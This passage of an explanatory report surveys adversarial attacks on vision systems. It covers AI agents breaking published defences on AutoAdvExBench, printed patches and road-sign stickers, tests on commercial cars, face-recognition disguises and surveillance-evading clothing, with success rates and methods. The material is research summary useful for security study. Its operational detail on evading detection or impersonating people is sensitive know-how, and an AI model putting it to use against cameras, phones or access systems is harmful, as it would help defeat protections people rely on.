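The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models were almost level on the course exercises, at 79% and 75%. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so 37% is best treated as a lower bound on what agents can do against real defences in late 2026.

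Even a perfect score on the benchmark would leave much of an attack undone. The benchmark gives the agent the target's source code, which an outsider rarely has, and requires it to produce only image files. An agent that solved every task would have automated the computation and the expert work around it, such as repairing old code and interpreting results. That would make a real difference to an attacker who has a good surrogate model but can't program, though it would do little for one who doesn't know which model a camera runs and can't see how the software responded to the shirt.

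Agents can also improve on known attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that started from existing attack code and devised methods that beat more than 30 published ones. However, the targets were language models, and the agents had full access to them.

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a user attack image models without writing code or using a coding agent. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as making a model mislabel a picture or fail to outline anything in it. A small language model converts the request into a list of numbers, and a second network turns those numbers into a faint pattern to add to the image. One trained system can carry out many different attacks, while older methods typically need a new computation for each goal.

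Sun and colleagues trained the system on surrogate models and tested it on other models. The attack succeeded on an average of 76.5% of images across seven classification tests against four versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. That equals the best earlier method in their comparison, so the plain-language interface did not weaken the attack. The success rate was only about 19% when the task was to caption the picture.

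Training the system required eight data-centre graphics processors, which puts it beyond most amateurs, but someone who obtained the trained system wouldn't have to repeat that step. The patterns are faint changes to a digital file, so they suit an uploaded photograph much better than a printed shirt.

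## Why do attacks that work on a computer often fail in the physical world?

A digital adversarial example reaches the model exactly as the attacker's software produced it. If the attacker prints the same pattern, the printer, the lighting and the camera all change it before it reaches the model. Road signs are the best-studied test case, partly because researchers can put up an altered sign, drive a car past it and check the dashboard to see which sign the car detected.

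### What a printed pattern loses

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the digital originals.

A distant camera can't capture a pattern's fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues designed patterns for vehicle roofs seen from the air, with 256 pattern pixels across 2 metres. From the height they assumed, each camera pixel covered about 7 by 7 pattern pixels and recorded only their average. The attack in the earlier 100-input example raised some inputs by 0.05 and lowered others by 0.05. If a camera blends a raised input with a lowered one, the two changes cancel.

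Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out two more limits. Many digital attacks change the whole image, but an attacker who puts stickers on a sign can't change the sky behind it. The faint changes that make digital attacks hard to notice may also be too faint for a camera to record.

A slanted view squashes the pattern, shadows darken parts of it, movement blurs it, and folds distort it if it is printed on cloth. The camera then adjusts the exposure, reduces noise and usually compresses the picture, which can wipe out faint changes, much as JPEG compression does when used deliberately as a defence.

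Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured the combined effect. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each from different positions. They had full access to the classifier, yet the patches produced the intended wrong label in only 45% of the photographs. From less than a metre away, the rate was 63% nearly head-on and 0.2% at angles above 45 degrees, but from 1 to 3 metres it was 67% at steep angles. Beyond 3 metres it was 20% to 25%.

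Researchers often test a patch without printing it, by pasting a flat image of it into a picture and stretching it to suit the viewing angle. This method predicted a 60% success rate for the close, steep views, where the real patches almost never worked. Its overall prediction was only about 6 percentage points too high, because errors in different positions partly cancelled out. A prediction that is fairly accurate on average can therefore be badly wrong for a camera in a particular position.

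### Optimising over many conditions

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, the averaging method behind the toolkits' adversarial patches. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It looks for the pattern that works best on average over many simulated conditions:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))]

In this formula, t is one simulated condition, such as a certain distance, angle and brightness, and t(x′) is the altered image as the model would receive it under that condition. P is the probability the model assigns to y, the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over all the conditions. There are too many conditions to try, so at each step the software draws a few at random, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern.

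Suppose one pattern gets the wanted label with probabilities of 99%, 10% and 5% at three distances, and another gets it with 70%, 65% and 60%. An attacker optimizing for the first distance alone would choose the first pattern, while one using expectation over transformation would choose the second.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, something else incorrect 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled as intended. Colours varied between prints, so the researchers included random colour errors in the simulated conditions.

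An attack designed to work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which people can notice more easily. The method also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work in conditions outside the simulated range.

Attackers can penalise patterns that won't print well. For each colour in the pattern, the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues adapted from earlier work on face recognition, multiplies together the distances between that colour and all the colours the printer can produce. If the colour matches one of them, the product is zero and there is no penalty. Another common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages fine noise.

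These penalties seem to matter less than the simulated conditions. Yuan and Zhang compared versions of the same attack inside three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. Patches made without expectation over transformation almost never worked away from the original viewpoint. Simulating changes in position and angle helped a lot, while simulating only blur or camera noise did almost nothing. Penalising unprintable colours and fine noise barely changed the range of positions in which a patch worked.

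Shrestha and colleagues also found that restricting a pattern to printable colours was less of a handicap than one might expect. They made one pattern from the printer's measured colours and another from an idealised set, with all other settings the same. In simulation, the printable pattern worked clearly better against three of six models that label every pixel of a picture, and worse against some other models. When they stuck printed decals on toy vehicles, the attack never worked. But the test was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the failure doesn't prove that the simulation was wrong.

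They also compared each pattern with an ordinary design of the same size. One detector lost 5.3% of the vehicles that carried the optimised pattern and 3.4% of those that carried the ordinary design. Almost any large sticker would therefore cause some of the errors that a reader might otherwise attribute to the optimised pattern.

A simulation can also leave out basic physical conditions. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, from the American company Two Six Technologies, describes an employee's two failed attempts to hide a person from a detector with everyday materials. The employee wrote software that placed small squares of coloured duct tape on a picture of a person until the detector missed the person. In the simulation, every square faced the camera in even light, but the roughly 70 squares of real tape followed the curves of the body and fell partly into shadow.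 The second attempt used larger pieces of cardboard and face masks covered in tape. These were meant to stay flat, but they were hard to keep on the body and pointing the right way. The employee later found an approach with everyday materials that did work.

### The stop-sign stickers

The best-known road-sign attack is by Eykholt and colleagues, who put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The stickers were arranged to look like street art. The classifier misread the sign as intended in all 15 laboratory photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at various angles. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of those frames.

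The result was important because a few stickers could still cause misclassification as distance and angle changed. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which they had built using a network design from CleverHans, and it covered only 17 kinds of sign. They also cropped the sign out of every frame by hand. When the crops were partly random, the average rate at which the classifier gave the chosen wrong label fell to 70%, although it still failed to label the sign as a stop sign 90% of the time.

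A car's vision system has to locate a sign before it can classify it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that printed attacks would not work on detectors in moving cars, because each pattern works only within a narrow range of distances. After the stickers from Eykholt's group appeared, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made the same argument about them, using data the group had shared.

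The word "currently" in that title proved necessary, because within months three of the four sceptics had fooled two standard detectors themselves. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported that the attack also worked with physical objects but needed large changes to the image. Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed-limit signs. It was still unclear how often such attacks would work on cars that the researchers had not picked in advance.

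### From one frame to a whole approach

Success rates such as 84.8% are measured per frame, but a car's camera captures a sign or another vehicle in many frames, and the car acts on all of them together. Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a vehicle in 85% of frames, and the vehicle is in view for 20 frames. If the frames are independent, the detector has about a 4% chance (0.85²⁰) of missing it in all 20. If a single detection is enough for the system to react, the attack would fail in about 96% of encounters.

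Real frames are not independent, because two frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same picture. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, which helps the attacker. If the 20 frames behave like four independent groups of five, the chance that the detector misses the car in all 20 rises to 0.85⁴, or 52%. If all 20 frames always give the same result, the chance is 85%.

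However, the success rate also changes with distance and angle, which helps the defender. A pattern that always works in the 17 frames taken from further away but never in the last three would fool the detector in 85% of frames, yet the detector would still find the car on every approach. The 4% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit, and finding the real figure requires testing whole approaches.

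The system's rule for combining frames matters just as much. Many systems ignore a single detection because it could be a false alarm. If the system in the example needs three detections in 20 independent frames, the attacker's chance of staying unnoticed rises from 4% to about 40%. Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to take a majority vote over several frames, so misleading 85% of the frames would nearly always be enough.

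A minimum confidence threshold for each frame can also block an attack. In 4 of the 15 laboratory photographs of the stickered sign, the classifier's confidence in the false speed limit was below 50%. A system that required at least 50% would not have displayed a false limit in those cases, though it would not have recognised a stop sign either.

Driving software also tracks objects from frame to frame, so that a car doesn't vanish from its record whenever the detector briefly misses it. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) calculated that an attack aimed only at the detector must succeed in over 98% of cases to affect the tracking, which no existing attack could do. But they also devised an attack on the tracker that succeeded nearly every time after altering an average of three frames of recorded driving footage, while attacks on the detector alone succeeded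 at most 25% of the time.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whole systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the United States and, on the roof of a car park, drove them past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. They tried the three published sign-hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks from the papers with the original researchers' advice. They computed each attack on two surrogate models.

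This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. Two worked in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against other models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign reader. One used Eykholt's method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests, so this car was easier to fool than the academic models. A later attack that had worked on a commercial car in its own paper fooled none of the four cars.

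Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the traffic-sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because they counted every car from each brand but tested only one model per brand.

The researchers also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars continued to register the sign until they had passed its position. For these cars, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, because one brief detection is enough to defeat it.

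To estimate the effect, they divided the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. The chance of hiding the sign is then the product of the success rates in all the stretches:

hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

The table shows the results for printed stop signs when the attacker has full access to the detector. RP2 is Eykholt's method, and SIB and FTE are the two later ones.

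| Attack | Average success per frame | Success at the worst distance | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, so the attack failed. The last column multiplies the rates for the distance ranges. Like the 20-frame calculation, this assumes independence, so the results may be too low.

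Memory can't fully explain why attacks fail on real cars. Wang and colleagues fooled only one car, which had memory, and the one car without memory resisted all six attacks they tried on it. Poor transfer from the surrogate models probably explains much of the difference, but nobody outside the manufacturers can check this.

### When memory helps the attacker

However, memory helps an attack that makes a car perceive a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. The chance of success is 1 minus the product of the failure rates in each stretch. With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, an attacker would hide a real sign only 3% of the time but make a false one appear 97% of the time.

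Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested this kind of attack on two commercial cars. They used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art to people but like road signs to a detector. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the posters showed a real sign. They drove each car past the posters ten times per arrangement, and the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. They had designed the posters on a surrogate model, without access to the cars' software, and they cleared each car's memory between runs so that earlier readings couldn't affect later ones.

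The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, and an attack counted as successful if a symbol appeared on a display. To find out whether a car would also brake, Ma and colleagues used a simulator, where their false stop sign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs. An older attack never made it stop, because the detector recognised the sign only at close range, too late for the vehicle to react. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues for testing attacks this way in general, using measures such as collision rates instead of detector errors.

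There are other signs that printed attacks are improving. Zhu and colleagues optimise one patch against several detectors at once and report that it keeps a high success rate after printing and in real scenes. Such reports are hard to compare because, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), physical tests are often unsystematic and present isolated successes that don't reveal a patch's limits.

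A second sensor such as radar could catch some of these errors, because a printed pattern doesn't change a vehicle's radar echo. Radar helps less with road signs, because their meaning is printed. A map could supply the expected speed limit, but for 12 of the 13 brands they checked, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the car uses anything besides the camera to read signs. The 28 failures came from the camera and its software alone, because no map would have listed temporary signs on a car-park roof.

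An attacker can also avoid the problems of distance and angle by altering the camera instead of the objects in front of it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker for the camera, with dots that stay in the same place in the picture however the scene moves. The attacker must be able to reach the camera, though. Face checks are an easier target, since the person being checked usually stands close to the camera, looks straight at it and holds still.

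## How well do cheap disguises work against facial recognition?

Even at close range, a disguise has to remain effective through several stages of processing. The difficulty depends on whether the wearer wants to avoid being recognised or to be mistaken for someone else.

### From a face to a match

*Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) describes the stages of an automatic facial recognition system. A camera records video, and a detector finds the faces in each frame and crops them out. The software aligns each crop to a standard position. A neural network then turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. The software compares this list with stored ones and accepts the best match if its score is above a threshold.

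A common score is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The top of the fraction multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the stored embedding were (1, 0) and the new one (0.8, 0.6), the similarity would be 0.8.

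Suppose a woman normally scores 0.7 against her own record, and the threshold for a match is 0.4. To dodge recognition, she needs a disguise that lowers her score by just over 0.3, and it doesn't matter whom she then resembles. To impersonate a colleague against whose record she scores 0.1, she needs a disguise that raises that score by 0.3, so it has to make her look more like that particular colleague. Dodging is therefore usually easier. A higher threshold makes dodging even easier and impersonation harder.

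Phones and passport gates compare a face with a single record. To get through, an attacker normally has to impersonate somebody, because avoiding a match only locks the attacker out. A watchlist search compares each face with every record on the list, and the people on the list want to avoid a match.

The two uses also need different thresholds. Zolfi and colleagues chose a threshold at which 1% of comparisons between different people produce a false match. With 1,000 names on a watchlist, a passer-by who isn't on it would match ten of them on average, so the operator would need a much stricter threshold. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) cites thresholds for ArcFace, a leading open model, that range from 0.328, where 10% of comparisons between different people match, to 0.823, where 0.1% do. At 0.823, the woman who scores 0.7 would go unrecognised even without a disguise.

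### Spectacle frames, a hat and a mask

In the best-known early experiment, described in *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterns on photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck them to the frames of real spectacles, for about $0.22 a pair. Computing a pattern could take more than four hours on a laptop.

Only three people, all members of the research team, wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. The team had full access to the two networks it attacked, having trained one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both networks picked the most likely person from a fixed set instead of comparing embeddings.

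In five of the six combinations of wearer and network, the frames prevented recognition in 97% to 100% of photographs. In the sixth, the original frames never worked. Of the people photographed for the 10-person network, only that wearer wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Larger frames raised his success rate to 80%.

Impersonation was much less reliable. The researchers chose each target at random and also calculated how often the attack would succeed if a match required at least 85% or 90% confidence, depending on the network.

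| Network | Wearer | Success | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Second | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Third (larger frames) | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | First | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third | 100% | 100% |

So an attacker who needs to pass for one particular person may simply be unlucky with the pairing.

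Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, without knowing its internals. They succeeded with all four pairs of people they tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries per pair. But they only altered image files for this test, and nobody wore the disguises. Randomly coloured frames were also enough to dodge Face++ in several images, so a dodging result is less convincing if the study didn't test an ordinary disguise for comparison.

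Komkov and Petiushko replaced the spectacles with a rectangle of printed paper on a hat. The computed patterns tended to look like raised eyebrows. The researchers tested the stickers on ten people aged 5 to 36, with full access to the facial recognition model, ArcFace. The sticker usually lowered the wearer's similarity score against their own record by more than 0.5, and nine of the ten people ended up at 0.2 or below. The researchers gave no success rate because it depends on the threshold, but 0.2 is below the lowest threshold for a match that they cite.

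The hat had to sit low, close to the eyes. Only four of the ten people tried other poses and lighting, and the sticker became less effective as they tilted their heads back. The sticker was also less effective against other facial recognition models. Komkov and Petiushko compared it with a bare hat, so the test doesn't show how much effect an ordinary sticker would have had.

The mask experiment by Zolfi and colleagues is better in this respect. They printed one pattern, meant to work for everybody, on a fabric face mask and had 30 people walk down a corridor past a network camera. Each person repeated the walk with a bare face and with several other masks. The system counted a person as identified if it recognised them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames.

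The system recognised bare faces in 75% of frames, people in ordinary blue masks in 53%, and people in the adversarial fabric mask in about 6%. The adversarial mask hid 29 of the 30 people, while none of the comparison masks hid more than 5. Two comparison masks, printed with the lower half of a man's or a woman's face, cut recognition to about 30% of frames. The system still identified at least 25 of the 30 wearers, because it had many chances during a walk down a corridor to recognise them in seven frames out of ten.

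The researchers had full access to the model here too, although the mask had a similar effect when they ran the recorded faces through other research models. Their match threshold was also lenient for a watchlist. A stricter one would miss more people in ordinary masks, so the printed pattern would probably offer less of an advantage.

### Light and make-up

Cameras can record infrared light that people can't see. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small device that shines a pattern of this light on the wearer's face without bystanders noticing. Its reported success rate of over 70% is the share of cases in a large dataset in which the researchers found a pattern that infrared light could produce and that should fool the model. It doesn't measure how many people got past a camera.

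An attack using visible light has been tested on more people. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test with 50 subjects that used an off-the-shelf camera and projector to attack two open-source systems and one commercial system. However, a projector aimed at one's own face is hard to use discreetly.

There is less evidence on make-up. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that researchers have studied adversarial make-up mainly for impersonation. It adds that physical attacks on face recognition often need special equipment or a pattern computed for each wearer, which makes them less practical than the price of the materials suggests.

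### Tests on commercial systems

Most of these disguises worked on models that the researchers could inspect. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) tested flat, spectacle-shaped patches with and without that access. In tests on image files, the patches made one face match a chosen other in at least 99% of 400 pairs when the researchers had the model, but in only 11% to 16% of pairs on a commercial service.

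The researchers did better with a patch that had the shape of a face as well as computed colouring. It covered the eyes and nose, and it matched the chosen person on the same service in 87% to 89% of pairs. They then 3D-printed patches of this kind, stuck them on volunteers' faces and tried to impersonate people on two phones and two access-control systems, without knowing how any of the four worked. They succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts on one device and in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 on the others, or 39 of 80 in total. Depth and infrared cameras can easily distinguish a flat patch from a face, but the printed patches have realistic contours. Pictures of them also passed four commercial fake-face tests 41 to 48 times out of 50.

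An attacker without access to the target model has to choose a good surrogate model. *FACESEC* (2021), a study of five face-recognition systems, found that knowing the target's network design helps such an attacker considerably more than knowing its training data.

More recently, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues tried to make dodging quicker to set up. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), they displayed adversarial patterns on a smartphone that the user held near the mouth. They tested the patterns on a commercial face-recognition camera in which the users were already enrolled, without access to its software. They computed each pattern on three open models at once, which took between ten minutes and an hour on their server.

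Five volunteers each tested five patterns per method, five times each, for a total of 125 trials per method. The two versions of the new attack stopped the camera from identifying the user correctly in 48% and 56% of trials. Three older methods, including the one behind Zolfi's mask, did so in 24% to 28%. That mask had hidden 29 of 30 people in the corridor, but the two results aren't directly comparable because here its pattern was shown on a small screen and tested against an unknown system. A black, white or randomly patterned screen did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face can't explain the result.

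Other new attacks still need tests like this one. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch, built without access to the model's internals, that made the wearer look more like strangers than like themselves in most of the video frames tested. *Ghost Attack* (October 2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion that makes a figure appear by reflection. The attacker places a reflection between the face and the camera, so the camera records the two mixed together. The researchers built it from consumer electronics and report a high success rate on five open-source models. They say it can also get past software that looks for fake or blended faces.

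According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), a central challenge for wearable attacks is getting them to transfer to unknown commercial systems that the attacker can't query.

### DiffProtect alters files, not faces

In December 2025, Biometric Update's *A new kind of digital camouflage emerges from DARPA AI research* reported that a tool called DiffProtect had worked against two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. The tool alters image files, such as portraits that people post online, so it cannot be worn as a disguise and has no effect on new pictures taken by someone else's camera.

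In *DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023), a model related to AI image generators splits a photograph into two codes, one for high-level features such as the shape of the face and one for fine detail. The software adjusts the first code in small steps until surrogate facial recognition models score the picture as closer to another chosen person, then rebuilds the photograph. The result may show a slightly different expression, but not the visible noise that older methods leave.

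The altered photographs matched the chosen person in 53% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset and which of three research models was attacked. Unaltered photographs did so in 1% to 7% of cases. These figures don't measure privacy directly, because a photograph can score above the threshold for two people at once. One that matches a stranger may still match the person it shows.

The evidence from commercial services is weaker than the news report suggests. The 2023 paper gives only Face++'s average confidence that an altered photograph showed the chosen person, which was 62.8% on one dataset and 58.0% on the other. Whether such a score counts as a match depends on the threshold. The abstract of the journal version by Liu, Lau and colleagues (2025) mentions one commercial service, not two.

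DiffProtect could help people whose photos end up in a company's search database built from the web, provided that no unaltered photos of them are already online. In a user study, about 80% of volunteers chose the photo altered by DiffProtect over those altered by other privacy tools as the one they would share. But the tool needs powerful hardware, and Biometric Update describes it as too slow for mainstream use.

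### When a photograph or an ordinary mask is enough

The simplest way to impersonate someone is to hold up their photograph, which requires no surrogate model because the picture already shows the right face. Sharif and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures from social networks fooled face recognition, but say that checks for a live face largely stop this.

Phones now seem to be good at rejecting such pictures. *UiAs* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested face unlocking on three popular models from each of four makers of phones and tablets. Conventional flat attacks, such as printed photographs and screen replays, failed on devices from all four makers. Realistic 3D masks of the owner, which cost about $2,000 each, unlocked the devices in 37% to 83% of attempts when worn by other people, depending on the maker. The masks worked by copying the owner's face, without an adversarial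 pattern. The researchers are proposing a new detector for such masks, so they have a reason to stress the threat, but they made 30 attempts per device.

Printed accessories are therefore useful for impersonation only in limited cases. A photograph is easier to use against a system that accepts flat objects, and a system that checks depth will probably reject a flat printed pattern too. An accessory could still help where a guard is watching or the system asks the user to blink, because most of the face is real. The 3D-printed pieces for the eyes and nose have a clearer advantage, since the attacker doesn't need a convincing copy of the whole face.

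Someone trying to dodge recognition can wear a hood or scarf, or simply look at the ground, instead of using a computed pattern. If the detector never finds a face, the later stages have no face to process. But a covered face can attract attention, and some places forbid it. An ordinary medical mask is less conspicuous but did little against a system prepared for masks. Against that system, the adversarial pattern made a large difference.

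### Border gates, phones and street cameras

None of these experiments tested a border gate. A traveller there has to match one passport photograph, usually with staff nearby, and would normally have to take off a hat or mask. Dodging is of little use because a rejected traveller can expect to see an officer. The closest evidence is the 3D-printed pieces that fooled two access-control systems, but an officer might notice one on a traveller's face. Chen and colleagues cite a report of a realistic mask at a border inspection.

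The evidence is more direct for phones. Cheap flat fakes failed on the recent devices that Chen and colleagues tested, while expensive masks often worked. Limiting attempts gives less protection than one might expect, because even at the lowest success rate, 37%, an attacker with five independent tries would get in about 90% of the time. Real tries with the same mask are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The attacker also needs the phone, enough pictures of its owner to model the face, and about $2,000, so selected victims are at greater risk than people who simply lose a phone.

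Street cameras are the most promising target for a cheap disguise, because the wearer only has to avoid recognition and a strict watchlist threshold makes that easier. But the evidence is also most indirect for these cameras. Zolfi's corridor resembled a surveillance camera's view, but the researchers knew the model, and the commercial camera in the 2026 test was checking users who held a phone to their faces. Sharif and colleagues describe street surveillance as a harder case because the wearer can't control the lighting or the distance. A person crossing a city also passes more than one camera. If a disguise worked against each camera 56% of the time, the best result in the 2026 test, and the outcomes were independent, the wearer would have about an 18% chance of getting past three cameras unrecognised.

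## Can a printed pattern hide a person or a car from a surveillance camera?

Many surveillance cameras use software that only looks for people or vehicles and doesn't try to recognise faces. When it detects a person or vehicle, it saves a picture or sends an alert. A printed pattern that makes the software miss someone prevents both. Researchers have often made such patterns work against software they had a copy of, but far less often when they didn't have a copy.

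### How a detector finds a person

An object detector first proposes far more boxes than there are objects in the picture. YOLOv2, a free detector that most of the early attacks targeted, divides the picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and proposes five boxes for each. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels has 400 squares, so it gets 2,000 boxes. The network gives each box a position, a size, an objectness score and a score for each class, such as "person" or "car". The software drops every box that scores below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same person, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and drops the others that overlap it.

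The spare boxes make a person hard to hide. Suppose three boxes around a man score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.4. If a pattern on his shirt lowers the first score to 0.1, the software simply reports the second box. To hide him, the pattern has to bring all three below 0.4. In practice, according to Wu and colleagues, hundreds or thousands of boxes can overlap one object. They designed their patterns to minimise a penalty added up over all the boxes:

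penalty = Σ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Here sᵢ is the score of box i, and a score above zero counts as a detection. A box that scores 1 adds 4 to the penalty, a box at 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the boxes that could still reveal the wearer.

### From cardboard to T-shirts

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented the first printed pattern for hiding people from a detector. Earlier attacks had targeted stop signs, which all look much the same, whereas people differ in build, clothes and pose. The researchers, at KU Leuven in Belgium, ran the YOLOv2 detector on photographs of pedestrians and pasted a pattern onto everyone it found. They then adjusted the pattern to lower the highest objectness score in the picture (the detector's estimate of how likely a region is to contain an object), with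 penalties for unprintable colours and fine noise. The finished patch was about 40 cm square, and a person could hold it in front of the body on a piece of cardboard.

In tests on image files, YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people who carried the pattern. It found 87% of those with a patch of random noise, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the effect. A pattern that lowered only the "person" score left 78% detected. Another, which lowered both scores, looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

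There are no such figures for the printed version. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and reported that it worked "quite well" when they held it in the right place. The patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

A printed shirt is easier to carry than a sheet of cardboard, but creases in the cloth distort the pattern. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, simulated creases when they computed their pattern. Their printed shirt fooled YOLOv2 57% of the time and Faster R-CNN 47% of the time, compared with 18% for an earlier patch. Wu and colleagues reached about 50% against YOLOv2 with printed sweatshirts, but these seldom fooled other detectors. Simulating creases made the sweatshirt patterns less effective, so creases may not have been the main problem.

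*Area is all you need* (Niederhut, 2023) offers a simpler explanation: the later patterns were bigger. Niederhut printed one pattern on shirts at two sizes and filmed a person wearing each from 2 metres away. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 43% of frames with the larger print and 22% with the smaller one. It detected the wearer of a shirt with a checkerboard on the front in every frame. When Niederhut repeated a small pattern over a whole shirt, the miss rate rose to 89%.

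Even an 89% success rate might not prevent an alert, because YOLOv2 still detected the wearer in roughly 22 of about 200 frames. When Niederhut shrank the pictures to a quarter of their width and height, which leaves about as much detail as if the wearer stood 8 metres away, the success rate fell to 7%.

The shirt did even worse against other detectors. It never fooled Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3, the successor to the detector it was made for, YOLOv2. A second pattern, built on YOLOv3, fooled YOLOv3 in every frame and YOLOv2 in 53% of frames, but never fooled Faster R-CNN. Some earlier papers had reported more success against detectors that a pattern wasn't made for, possibly because they used average precision, the usual score for detectors. That score falls when a detector draws several broken boxes around a person instead of one good one, even though a guard would still get the alert.

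Niederhut also tried to reproduce three published clothing attacks and couldn't match their reported success. This is fairly weak evidence against the attacks, because Niederhut copied the patterns from screenshots of the papers and apparently printed one smaller than the original, and another pattern's inventors had never tested it on real cloth.

Newer designs try to overcome these limits. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that volunteers went undetected while wearing printed patches only 24 cm square, so size may matter less than Niederhut's results suggest. A chest patch disappears from view when the wearer turns, so *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) describes shirts, trousers and hats with patterns computed to work over a whole walk. In these studies, though, the researchers chose the detectors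 themselves.

### One researcher and 31 million tests

The best-known recent attempt to turn this research into clothing is noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City. Wilmore (2026) reports in *No Recognition* that Swearingen started it after thinking about going to a protest and worrying that cameras could identify the people who attended. His software takes a picture of a person in plain clothes, replaces the clothes with a generated pattern and checks how each detection model responds.

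Swearingen ran 31.7 million of these digital tests, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He used AI throughout, including to generate the patterns, test them and pick the best. He told Wilmore that his home computer would have needed about seven years, but a regional start-up programme provided a faster machine, which cut this to three months. The blog post *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) mentions failed shirts covered in text and in dozens of human faces, which Swearingen tried before the dense geometric patterns he uses now.

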